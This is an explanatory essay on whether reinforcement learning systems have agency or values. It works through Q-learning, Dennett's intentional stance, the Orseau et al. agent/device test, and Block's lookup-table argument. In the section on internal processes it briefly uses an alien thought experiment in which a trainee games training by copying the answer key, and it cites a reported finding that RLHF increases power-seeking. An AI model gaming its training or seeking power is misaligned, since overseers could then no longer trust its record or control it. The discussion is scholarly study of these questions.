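# Whether reinforcement learning systems have agency or values, and what would make such claims true

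## What reinforcement learning produces, and the question about it

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system gets better at a task by trial and error. The system produces an action, receives a number that scores the result, and is then changed slightly to make high-scoring courses of action more likely. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, to control robots, and to train the language models behind today's chatbots. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas distinguishes three things the name covers: the problem of how something can improve its behaviour by interacting with its surroundings, the algorithms that solve this problem, and the research field that studies both.

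Researchers call a system that learns by reinforcement an "agent", and people often say that the trained system wants to win, pursues a goal or values one outcome above another. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such statements are literally true and what would make them true. Much of the disagreement depends on how these systems work.

At each step the system receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and outputs one of a set of possible *actions*. The environment, meaning everything outside the system, then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. It also returns a *reward*, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. A designer writes the rule that sets the rewards. A maze-running robot might get −1 for every step until it escapes, so that short routes score better than long ones. A chess program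 might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

The quantity that training is meant to increase is the total reward over the long run, and in most set-ups later rewards count for less. If $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward, the cumulative discounted reward from time $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at once, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

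A *policy* maps what a system observes to the probabilities of its possible actions. A *value estimate* is a prediction of the cumulative discounted reward that will follow from a given state, or from a given action in that state, assuming the system follows a particular policy afterwards.

### A corridor worked by hand

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in a 1989 doctoral thesis, is among the simplest methods that learn value estimates. It keeps one number, written $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After every step it corrects the number for the action just taken:

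$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new state. The first two terms in the bracket form a new prediction by adding that reward to the discounted estimated value of the best next action. The whole bracket is the difference between the new prediction and the old one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference is added to the old prediction.

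One example is a corridor with two cells, s1 and s2. Moving right from s1 leads to s2 and earns nothing. Moving right from s2 leads out of the corridor, earns 10 and ends the run. Moving left from s2 leads back to s1, moving left from s1 bumps into the wall, and neither earns anything. The discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all four estimates start at 0.

On the first pass, all estimates are 0, so the system picks at random. Suppose it goes right twice. The step from s1 changes nothing, because the reward is 0 and the estimates for s2 are still 0. The step from s2 earns 10, while the estimate was 0. The system adds half the difference to the estimate, so Q(s2, right) becomes 5.

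Suppose chance sends the system right from s1 again on the second pass. The reward is still 0, but the best estimate in s2 is now 5, so the new prediction is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and Q(s1, right) moves halfway there, to 2.25. The estimate has risen even though no reward has ever immediately followed that action, because credit for the 10 has moved back one cell. In a longer corridor, it would keep moving back on later passes.

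| After pass | Q(s1, right) | Q(s2, right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| in the limit | 9 | 10 |

From the third pass on, a system that always takes the action with the highest estimate will go straight to the exit. (Designers usually mix in some random actions, since the estimate for an action can't improve if the system never tries it.) By then the system has stored only four numbers, none of which records that moving right from s1 leads to s2.

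Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge on the correct ones with probability 1 if the system keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. In the corridor, a fixed rate is good enough because nothing there is random. The proof also requires a table with a separate entry for each state and action, which is unworkable for a task like playing a video game from the screen. For such tasks, engineers use a neural network, a large adjustable formula that computes the estimates from the input. The guarantee no longer holds, but the method can still work very well. A main example in Butlin (2022), *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, is DQN, the "deep Q-network" of 2015, which reached human-level scores on Atari games with the pixels as its input and the game score as its reward. Other methods adjust the policy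 directly, raising the probability of actions that preceded high reward.

### What exactly is the system?

The name "DQN" can refer to at least four things. The first is the training algorithm, which changes a network in response to reward. The second is a trained network, a particular set of numbers that the algorithm has produced. There are many such networks because, as Butlin notes, DQN's developers trained it separately on each game, and training on a new game wiped out its ability to play the old one. The third is the policy that a trained network computes, an abstract mapping that could also exist as a table on paper. The fourth is the running system, a machine that repeatedly executes a policy with its inputs and outputs connected to an environment.

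A claim about agency can be about an algorithm or a running system, and evidence for one kind of claim may not be evidence for the other. "Q-learning seeks reward" is about an algorithm, while "this robot is trying to reach the door" is about a running system. A file of network weights on a disk does nothing. Butlin's claim that some artificial systems could be agents covers only particular implementations, not algorithms as such.

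It also matters whether the system is still learning. Engineers often train a network to some level of performance and then freeze it, which fixes its policy. Suppose two copies of the corridor system have each made two passes, and one is then frozen. Now the reward at the exit changes from 10 to −10. The copy that is still learning goes right once more, and its estimate for leaving s2 falls from 7.5 to −1.25. That is below its estimate of 0 for going left, so it will go left the next time it reaches s2. The frozen copy will keep leaving through the exit, because reward no longer affects its policy.

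*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes the field's tendency to treat learning as a search that can stop once it has found a solution, and recommends more work on systems that keep adapting. Much talk about what "the agent" wants uses words that fit the learning process to describe the fixed system it produces.

### With and without a model

Q-learning is *model-free*, which means it learns which actions lead to reward without learning how the environment responds to them. *Model-based* methods also learn how the environment responds. One model-based algorithm, R-Max, keeps one table of which state is likely to follow each action and another of the reward to expect in each state. To choose an action, it works through the possible sequences of actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead, adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence, and takes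 the first action of the best one. This is *planning* in the sense used here, which is choosing an action by computing and comparing the consequences of several possible actions.

In the corridor, a model-based system can record after one pass that going right from s1 leads to s2 and that going right from s2 earns 10. At the start of its second run, it can compute 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going right. The Q-learner needs two passes to reach 2.25 for the same move. If the model-based system is later told that the exit now gives a reward of −10, its next calculation in s1 uses that information, whereas the Q-learner has to take the exit and receive the bad reward before any of its numbers change. However, a model can be wrong, and searching through it takes computation at every step.

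The two approaches can produce the same moves. A Q-learner with good estimates behaves as if it had looked ahead, although when it acts it only picks the action with the highest estimated value.

Language models go through reinforcement learning late in their training. A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, where the word that actually comes next is the right answer. Developers then have the model write whole responses, score them, and adjust the network to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. In InstructGPT, an early case from 2022, the scores reflected human judgement. Developers now also use problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns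 to the possible continuations.

### "Value" and "agent" as technical terms

In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a state or action is the future reward expected from it. A person's values, in the ordinary sense, are what that person cares about or seeks for its own sake. From here on, "values" has its ordinary meaning, and "value estimate" refers to the technical one.

Something can have a high value in one sense and little or none in the other. In Haas's example of making coffee, drinking the coffee may be worthwhile in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, yet grinding has a high expected value because it is a necessary step. Moving right from s1 is similar, since it earns no reward but its value estimate rises towards 9. So a high value estimate often belongs to something we would ordinarily call a means, whereas people who talk about someone's values are usually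 talking about ends. The 2.25 in the corridor system is a value estimate by definition, but we need a separate argument to establish whether the system has any values.

"Reward" is also easy to misread, since in ordinary life a reward is something the recipient likes. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, warn against confusing the theoretical terms "agent", "environment", "learning" and "reward" in reinforcement learning with the everyday words. In their account, an agent is a formal entity specified in the description of the algorithm and need not be a whole organism. When researchers describe an animal or a robot in these terms, they often count parts of its body as part of the environment.

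This use of "agent" is a textbook convention older than deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that took off around 2012. Watkins and Dayan wrote about a "computational agent" in 1992, when they had only a table of numbers in mind. Sutton and Barto's teaching slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, present the whole subject as an interface between agent and environment. Control engineers have other words for the same parts (controller, controlled system, control signal), but textbook writers preferred the newer ones because more readers would understand them. The convention does not come with a theory of what an agent is. Abel and colleagues point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but no agreed counterpart for an agent; Q-learning is only one example of the logic an agent might run on. Some philosophers think the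 label is correct and others think it misleads, but engineers' use of it is not evidence either way.

### Four maze runners and three questions

Suppose four systems run a maze with one entrance and one exit. In each cell, all four make the same move, and they all reach the exit by the shortest route. Any training they had is over.

- The hand-written table lists one move for each cell. A programmer worked out the moves from a plan of the maze and typed them in.
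- The copying network learned from records of a skilled runner. For each cell in the records, training nudged the network towards the move that the runner had made there. It never received a reward, and nothing it put out during training affected which cell it was given next.
- The Q-learning network began with random moves and received a reward at the exit. Over many runs, credit passed back from the exit to the entrance as it did in the corridor. It now takes whichever move has the highest value estimate.
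- The planning program explored the maze and built up a model of which move leads where and what it earns. In each cell it searches ahead through the model, compares the routes and takes the first step of the best one.

All four follow the same policy in this maze, but they would not all respond the same way to tampering. If an engineer adds a newly blocked passage to the planning program's model, the program changes its moves wherever the blockage matters, whereas the table would need new entries cell by cell and the two networks would need retraining.

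The first question is whether systems like these have agency or values. The agency at issue is the minimal kind that separates agents from things that only react or perform a function. Butlin's example of a non-agent is the heart, which has a function and can perform it well or badly. An agent in this minimal sense need not make plans with others, feel emotions or reflect on its motives, as human agents do. Having values may well require more than agency. The Q-learning network could conceivably have a goal, an outcome towards which its moves are directed, without caring about anything.

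A second question is whether we can legitimately *model* such a system as an agent within a limited domain, meaning a stated range of situations, actions and time. Doing so could be legitimate even if the answer to the first question is no. Neo-classical economists, as Haas describes them, explain people's choices as if each person maximised an internal value function, and they mostly treat that function as a theoretical construct. Similarly, someone could say that all four runners "want" to reach the exit, and predict every move correctly.

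The third question is what the answers depend on. If they depend only on behaviour, they are the same for all four runners, at least while the runners stay in this maze. If they depend on the processes that now generate the behaviour, the planning program has a claim that the hand-written table lacks, and the Q-learning network is a hard case. If they depend on history, the two systems that reward helped to form may differ from the other two, even though the copying network and the Q-learning network could be almost indistinguishable inside. Some philosophers would deny that any of the four is an agent, because an agent has to maintain itself as living things do, and none of the runners has anything at stake in reaching the exit.

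## The view that agency is a pattern in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of the view that agency depends only on behaviour. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. He holds that if this method yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires, without having to meet any further condition.

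### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett calls methods of prediction "stances". Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner.

Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores a thing's physics and assumes that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Such predictions fail if the clock breaks.

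Someone who takes the *intentional stance* towards a thing predicts its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. (Philosophers call a state "intentional" if it is about something, as a belief can be about the milk in the fridge.) They work out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. A person playing against a chess computer usually knows nothing about its code, but can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. This method rarely picks out a single move, but it narrows the many legal moves to a handful of likely ones.

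Dennett applies the stance to people, other mammals, clams, thermostats and, to a small extent, lightning, which an electrician once described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. One worry is that the stance works on everything. Dennett considers a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. He replies that this description gives us no new power to predict, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

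A falling stone also fails the test, because saying that it "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes this example from a later essay by Dennett, *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

The thermostat is a borderline case, because the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" is about as short as the rule "if it's colder than the setting, turn on the boiler". Dennett grants it perhaps half a dozen beliefs with very little content. The same mechanism, wired to other parts, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the thermostat itself makes its states about heat.

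Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes it harder to find another job that the machine could do unchanged, and so more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about this room and its heat. Dennett holds that there is "no magic moment" at which real belief begins.

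Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test that would help with simple cases. The test is whether describing behaviour by its goal tells us something that a mechanical description would leave out. An animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different sensory inputs, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that those movements share and its other movements lack. Describing them all as food-seeking therefore passes the test. A thermostat fails because it has only one way of raising the temperature, which the mechanical description covers completely.

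Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, applies a graded version of the view to current AI. A system has agency, for Ward, to the extent that describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful. Ward treats this as essentially equivalent to the system adapting robustly, across a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. A reinforcement learning system that adapts well at chess or Go but can't act coherently anywhere else would have a rather low degree of agency.

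### Why Dennett calls the patterns real

Someone could accept all this and still think that beliefs and desires are a convenient fiction for people who can't do the physics. Dennett takes up a version of this objection from Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors without needing to think of the broker as wanting anything. This would suggest that people are believers only from the point of view of creatures with limited minds.

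Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. The broker could have ordered the shares with countless other finger movements, or by speaking different words, and the market would have carried on in the same way. All these possible movements are ways of ordering the shares, but someone who tracks only particles has no means of grouping them. So although anyone can choose whether to take the intentional stance, how well it would work is an objective fact.

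Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) uses the mathematics of data compression to make the idea of a pattern more exact. One can always transmit a picture made of 900 black or white dots by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black and white bars with a few stray dots, a description such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes fewer bits. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the full list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

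Dennett applies this to a chess player built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, a general-purpose computer can be built out of these cells, and it can be programmed to play chess. Because the rule is completely known, anyone patient enough could predict the grid's future perfectly by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognises the chess player can instead predict what it will do by looking for White's best move. That prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

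Dennett accepts that, on his view, two people might interpret someone's beliefs and desires differently, each predict that person's behaviour well over many years, and still disagree about particular cases, each treating the other's successes as noise. There may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. In that case both patterns are real, and which to use is a practical choice. This is a weaker realism than most people have in mind when they ask what a system "really" wants.

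### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues devised a way to calculate when the intentional stance does better than the other stances, which Dennett had not supplied. Their method applies to a simplified setting in which a system receives inputs and produces outputs one step at a time. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description.

A *device* description is a rule that maps what has happened so far directly to the probabilities of the next output. An *agent* description specifies a goal, and the observer works out which actions would best achieve it in the environment. Both kinds of description can apply to the same machine, and both give a probability to each of its outputs.

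The observer does not know which rule or which goal is the right one, so the method averages over many. Each candidate device gets a prior weight, and the weighted average of the probabilities they give to the whole sequence of outputs is $M_d$. The same averaging over candidate goals gives $M_g$. If the observer starts out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

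$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}$$

where $x$ stands for the inputs so far and $y$ for the outputs. Whichever kind of description made the observed outputs less surprising gains probability.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. They chose the paths of a triangle that can move up, down, left or right. A device in this world can react only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell (wall, empty, or one of the four balloons) and four possible last moves, a device can face 24 situations, and there are more than 100 trillion ways to assign one move to each. The averaged device description effectively learns from the triangle's moves. When a situation first comes up, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle keeps making the same move in that situation,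 the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

The agent description has four candidate goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the method computes the best moves from every position and assumes that the agent makes one of them with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a worse move with probability $\epsilon$. The observer doesn't know how error-prone the agent is, so the method averages over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. If every move in a route of $T$ moves is the only best one, the route's average probability is $1/(T+1)$. A 19-move route of this kind would get a probability of 1/20, far higher than the probability of guessing 19 moves in a row.

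The scores are negative natural logarithms because the probabilities of whole paths are tiny. A lower score means a better prediction, and a difference of 0.69 between two scores means that one probability is twice the other.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Probability of "agent" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | A few in a billion |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
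| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Over 99.99% |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

On the straight path to the magenta balloon, the scores differ by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. The probability that the triangle is a device is therefore

$$P(\text{device})=\frac{e^{-18.16}}{e^{-18.16}+e^{-11.31}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{6.85}}\approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%.

A system can count as an agent without being efficient. On the slow route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The agent description still did much better than a description in terms of reactions, because the balloon is hard to reach and no simple set of reactions leads there.

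The random path had 100 moves. Giving each of the four possible moves a probability of 1/4 every time would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, and both descriptions did worse than that. In Dennett's terms, neither captured a real pattern, but the method still returns a 92% probability of "device" because it assumes that one of the two descriptions must be right. A high probability of "agent" likewise means only that the goals tested predicted the behaviour better than the reactions tested.

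On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. This looks like a very inefficient way to pursue any single goal, and the agent description scored 92.14, worse than the device description's 64.49. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent's goal to change along the way, with changes becoming less likely as the path went on. The agent score fell to 30.30, and "agent" became a near certainty. The triangle's moves were the same in both calculations, so the result changed only because the observer's assumptions about agents had changed.

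### A Go player that doesn't look ahead

Orseau and colleagues claim that a system can strongly invite the intentional stance even if it only reacts. Their example is AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2016. The full program searches through possible continuations of the game, but its policy network just takes a board position and outputs probabilities for the next move. This network plays at a high level without search. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

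If that is right, agency doesn't require planning, and the behaviour view conflicts with the view that an agent must weigh up the consequences of its actions. But the claim is informal, because Orseau and colleagues did not run their calculation on AlphaGo. The comparison also makes the agent description look simpler than it is, because it counts the short statement of the goal but not the work of finding out how to achieve it. To predict the next move from "it wants to win", the observer has to know which moves are good, and in Go that takes either great skill or a great deal of computation.

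An observer without that skill can still usefully predict that the network will probably beat an ordinary player. Dennett makes a similar point about people. We can often predict which side a politician will take in a speech, even though we can't predict the exact words.

### Goals and beliefs together

In the grid world, the observer knows the layout and assumes that the agent is acting in it. But people often act on false beliefs, and someone walking to a shop they don't know has closed is still pursuing a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a framework in which the observer attributes goals and beliefs together.

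They do this with what they call a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that comes with a success signal. The environment represents the world as the system supposedly takes it to be, which may be nothing like the real one. The signal marks whether success has occurred at a given step, and the system can't observe it. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. If its actual policy is the best possible one for some teleo-environment, an observer can consistently treat it as a rational agent with that goal and those beliefs.

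McGregor and colleagues also prove that an attribution of this kind can stay consistent as the system gains experience. If a policy is optimal for one teleo-environment, what remains of the policy after a further step is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update is close to the ordinary Bayesian one, but it also assumes that success has not happened yet. Suppose a system's first step usually succeeds and leads to room X, but sometimes fails and leads to room Y, and the system can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Even if the system is in X nine times out of ten, it should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing and so its choice matters only in Y. It therefore behaves as if it believed it was in Y. The result can fail for systems with limited memory.

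Their other main result is a proof that every system, including the lectern, has at least one interpretation of this kind, which is a problem for anyone hoping to recognise agents by their behaviour alone. For any deterministic system, there is an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently rule out success, so that behaviour is the only optimal one. A system that acts partly at random can't be *uniquely* optimal, since its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones that would each do equally well, but it is still optimal in an environment where nothing it does makes any difference.

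McGregor and colleagues point out that this is a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues. Any behaviour can be described in terms of goals, so such a test can work only if it treats some goals and beliefs as better explanations than others. McGregor and colleagues' own framework can't yet do that, so they have not yet formalised Dennett's requirement that the stance be useful for prediction. They regard the trivial interpretations as almost never useful, and suspect that studying agents with limited reasoning ability will provide a way to rule them out.

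### How much depends on the observer

The grid-world method avoids trivial goals by allowing only four, so it cannot detect any others. When the triangle walks along and turns at every wall, Orseau and colleagues classify its path as a device's, and remark that one might be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls". However, avoiding walls was not a candidate goal. A triangle that headed straight for an empty corner would be at the same disadvantage, because reaching that corner is not a candidate goal either. More generally, someone could object that the method measures the observer's assumptions as much as the system, since the answer depends on the candidate goals, the candidate devices and the prior weights.

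Orseau and colleagues largely accept this. They call their definition of agency relative, and say that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also suggest making the choice of priors less arbitrary by treating every possible computer program as a candidate device and giving a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. They write that the effect of the prior "quickly vanishes with evidence". An observer who uses this prior will soon predict almost as well as someone who knew the true program from the start.

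With enough observation, the choice of prior stops mattering for predicting the next output, but it can still affect whether the system is classed as an agent or a device. A program that works out what an agent would do and then does it also counts as a device. A device description can therefore copy any such agent by including the planning program, which adds a fixed amount to its length however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues recognise this difficulty and mention an alternative prior that also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. That penalty can be so heavy on devices that nearly everything looks like an agent, because agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time spent planning. To correct for this, they suggest counting the length of each goal twice, but watching the system for longer won't show whether twice is the right number.

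Dennett called it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one, so he would not be happy with a purely relative definition. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett's view to AI safety, leans towards such a definition. It recommends that people stop debating whether AI systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, given the information available to us. The two positions are closer than they sound, because once someone has fixed the candidate goals, the candidate devices and the weights, it is an objective fact which description predicts better. The remaining dispute is whether any one way of fixing them is correct, and neither Dennett's criterion of compression nor the Bayesian calculation settles it.

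### The verdict on the four maze runners

Suppose the route through the maze takes 30 moves, with one best move in each cell, and reaching the exit is the only candidate goal. Under Orseau and colleagues' method, the agent description gives this route a probability of 1/31, for a score of 3.43. A device description that has to learn a separate move for each cell gives it a probability of (1/4)<sup>30</sup>, for a score of 41.59. An observer who starts undecided will end up almost certain that all four runners, including the hand-written table, are agents.

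If the observer has a copy of the programmer's list of moves, the list predicts each move with certainty, so the device description scores 0 and the probability of "agent" drops to 1 in 32. The same holds for all four, since the list predicts the two networks and the planning program just as well. One can reply that a fair comparison has to count the length of the list, which is 60 bits at two bits a move. Counting it restores the first result, at least for an observer who can see the plan of the maze and easily find the shortest route.

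On Dennett's view, it is true, not just convenient, to say that all four runners want to reach the exit, to the extent that saying so predicts what they do. They want the exit as an end and each move as a means. But they want these things only in about the sense that a thermostat wants something, because each runner receives one of a few dozen cell labels and outputs one of four moves, and the same machinery could steer anything else with the same layout. They would do worse on Bennett's test, because each has only one way of getting to the exit from any given cell.

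If someone blocks a passage on the route, only the planning program of the four will change course as the intentional stance predicts, and only once its model includes the blockage. Over this wider range of situations it has the better claim to agency, because of how it behaves and not because it searches internally. A table with an entry for every cell under every possible blockage would behave the same way and have an equally good claim. Many philosophers take this as a reason to examine a system's internal workings.

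## The view that agency depends on internal processes

In *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023), the AI safety writer Max H says it often helps to model a system trained by reinforcement learning as an agent within a particular domain. But Max H thinks that whether such a system really has agency or values depends on the internal processes that generate its behaviour, and that no AI system at the time clearly had either.

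A thought experiment in the same essay shows how different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Aliens teach a captive human to predict alien text. After each wrong answer, they operate on the human's brain to make the right answer more likely next time. One day the instructor leaves the answer key in view, and the human, who wants the operations to stop, starts reading from it. The aliens see near-perfect predictions and end the training. The human's record looks like that of someone who has learned to predict alien text, but it came from copying the answers, and the human's accuracy will fall once the answer key is gone.

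One commenter objected that the human starts with goals, such as avoiding surgery, while a network starts training with none. This difference makes the story a poor guide to what networks will learn, but the story still gives a reason to examine what causes a good record. Max H admitted giving little evidence for the claim about AI systems, and a judgement about 2023 systems may not hold for later ones.

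### When to call a policy an agent

Max H's essay was a response to the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who agreed in a reply that some of the wording it criticised had been imprecise. Later in 2023, Turner argued that people should not call a trained policy an agent before they know how it works. Turner compared this to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" at the start of an investigation. People can call the system a "policy" without assuming that it is an agent.

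Turner describes a hypothetical network that looks three steps ahead, predicts how many diamonds each course of action would lead to, and chooses the course with the most. Turner thinks "agentic" is the right word for that computation because it involves planning towards a goal that the network represents internally. Another network might collect just as many diamonds through a large set of reactions, such as turning towards anything that glitters, so their training scores would not distinguish the two.

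Turner had long accepted that reinforcement learning tends to create agents, and came to suspect that the field's vocabulary was the main reason for believing it. Turner considered five pieces of evidence for the belief:

- Engineers use reinforcement learning for video games and robots, and these tasks seem to call for autonomous action. Turner counted this as weak evidence.
- The method can strengthen behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Turner did not think this was strong evidence either, since the method may simply provide a training signal in more situations.
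- In many of these methods, what a policy does now affects the data it will learn from later. This might favour policies whose actions set up their own later actions, but Turner called this idea vague and gave it little weight.
- One study of language models reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback increases power-seeking, among other things. Turner had only skimmed it, and thought it might turn out to be persuasive.
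- Humans and other animals seem to learn partly by something like reinforcement, and some humans are agentic some of the time. Turner accepted this as some evidence.

Turner leaned towards thinking that reinforcement learning can combine abilities from earlier training into the pursuit of goals, but considered the question unsettled. None of the five involves looking inside a trained network, which Turner's own criterion requires.

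A commenter offered a better argument. When a network learns by copying, training corrects every output. In reinforcement learning, a long run of actions may bring a single reward at the end, so the network has to learn useful steps that aren't rewarded themselves, and it has more freedom in how to produce them. The commenter thought this makes internal representations of goals more likely. They still aren't inevitable, since the corridor system learned a useful first step by storing four numbers, none of which represented the exit.

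Other commenters doubted that reinforcement learning is special. Language models imitate text written by people who pursue goals, so a model may pick up goal-directed habits before it receives any reward. Developers can also train a model on human preferences using direct preference optimisation, which in its basic form fits the model to recorded preferences without having it write new responses. In theory, the best possible result is the same as for the usual reinforcement learning method. If the two methods produce similar systems, knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning is little help in judging whether the result is an agent.

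### A function and a running system

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, was an awkward case for Turner's use of the word "policy". Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with a search, and engineers call part of the network the "policy network". A commenter asked whether Turner would also use "policy" for the whole process that turns a board position into a move, including the search.

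The word "policy" can describe what a network computes alone and also the different, stronger policy it computes with search. Sutton and Barto's textbook supports this usage, since it allows a policy to be anything from a lookup table to an extensive search. The word is therefore neutral about how a system chooses its actions. Agency in Turner's sense depends on those internal processes, so a complete description of a system's policy can't settle whether the system is an agent, because a searching program and a table can compute the same policy.

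Max H, commenting on Turner's argument, added that a policy could not be an agent in any case, because only a running system could act. Someone objected that people would then stop being agents whenever they fell asleep. Max H replied that a sleeping person, unlike an unused policy, still has working senses and may have set an alarm.

Several commenters still wanted to keep the word "agent". One pointed out that "policy" can't replace it everywhere, because several agents in a simulation may share one policy. Turner was not asking the whole field to change its terms, and this part of the dispute is about clear communication rather than what agents are.

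### A machine that only looks things up

Turner's criterion assumes that two systems can behave alike while only one of them is an agent. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument for a claim of this kind, although it is about intelligence rather than agency. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone says in a conversation. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

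Block imagines a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, only "the intelligence of a toaster". It holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. An enormous team of programmers writes out every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth line of one of them. It continues in this way, so it has a sensible reply to everything the judge types.

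Block compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. Anyone who learns the trick will stop crediting the player with the moves. However, Block judges the machine by how it works now, not by where its lines came from. If the same machine had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, he would think it just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be of the most elementary kind.

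Block argues that the same method could in principle control a robot that behaves like a person in every situation, since senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a finite time. Such a robot would retrieve each movement from storage without comparing possible actions. If agency requires that comparison, the robot isn't an agent. But a defender of the behaviour view can accept that the robot doesn't think and still call it an agent in the minimal sense, because minimal agency isn't meant to require thought.

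### Tables that could exist and tables that couldn't

One reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Block estimates that it would store 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows for longer remarks and arrives at about 10<sup>17,500</sup> entries. Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper, suggested redefining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search.

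Block answers that this revision gives up the behaviour view, because it adds a condition on internal processing. He also argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his target is a claim about what intelligence is. But if a lookup table large enough to hold an hour's conversation could not exist in the actual universe, then anything that holds such a conversation must work in some other way. Behaviour in a large enough domain can therefore be evidence about internal processes.

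In a small domain, we may be unable to tell from behaviour whether a system searches for its answers or looks them up in a table, because such tables are easy to build. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, each of which is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 positions. A program that searches every continuation and a table that stores its answers will play identically. Chess programmers have compiled tables of perfect play for endgames with up to seven pieces.

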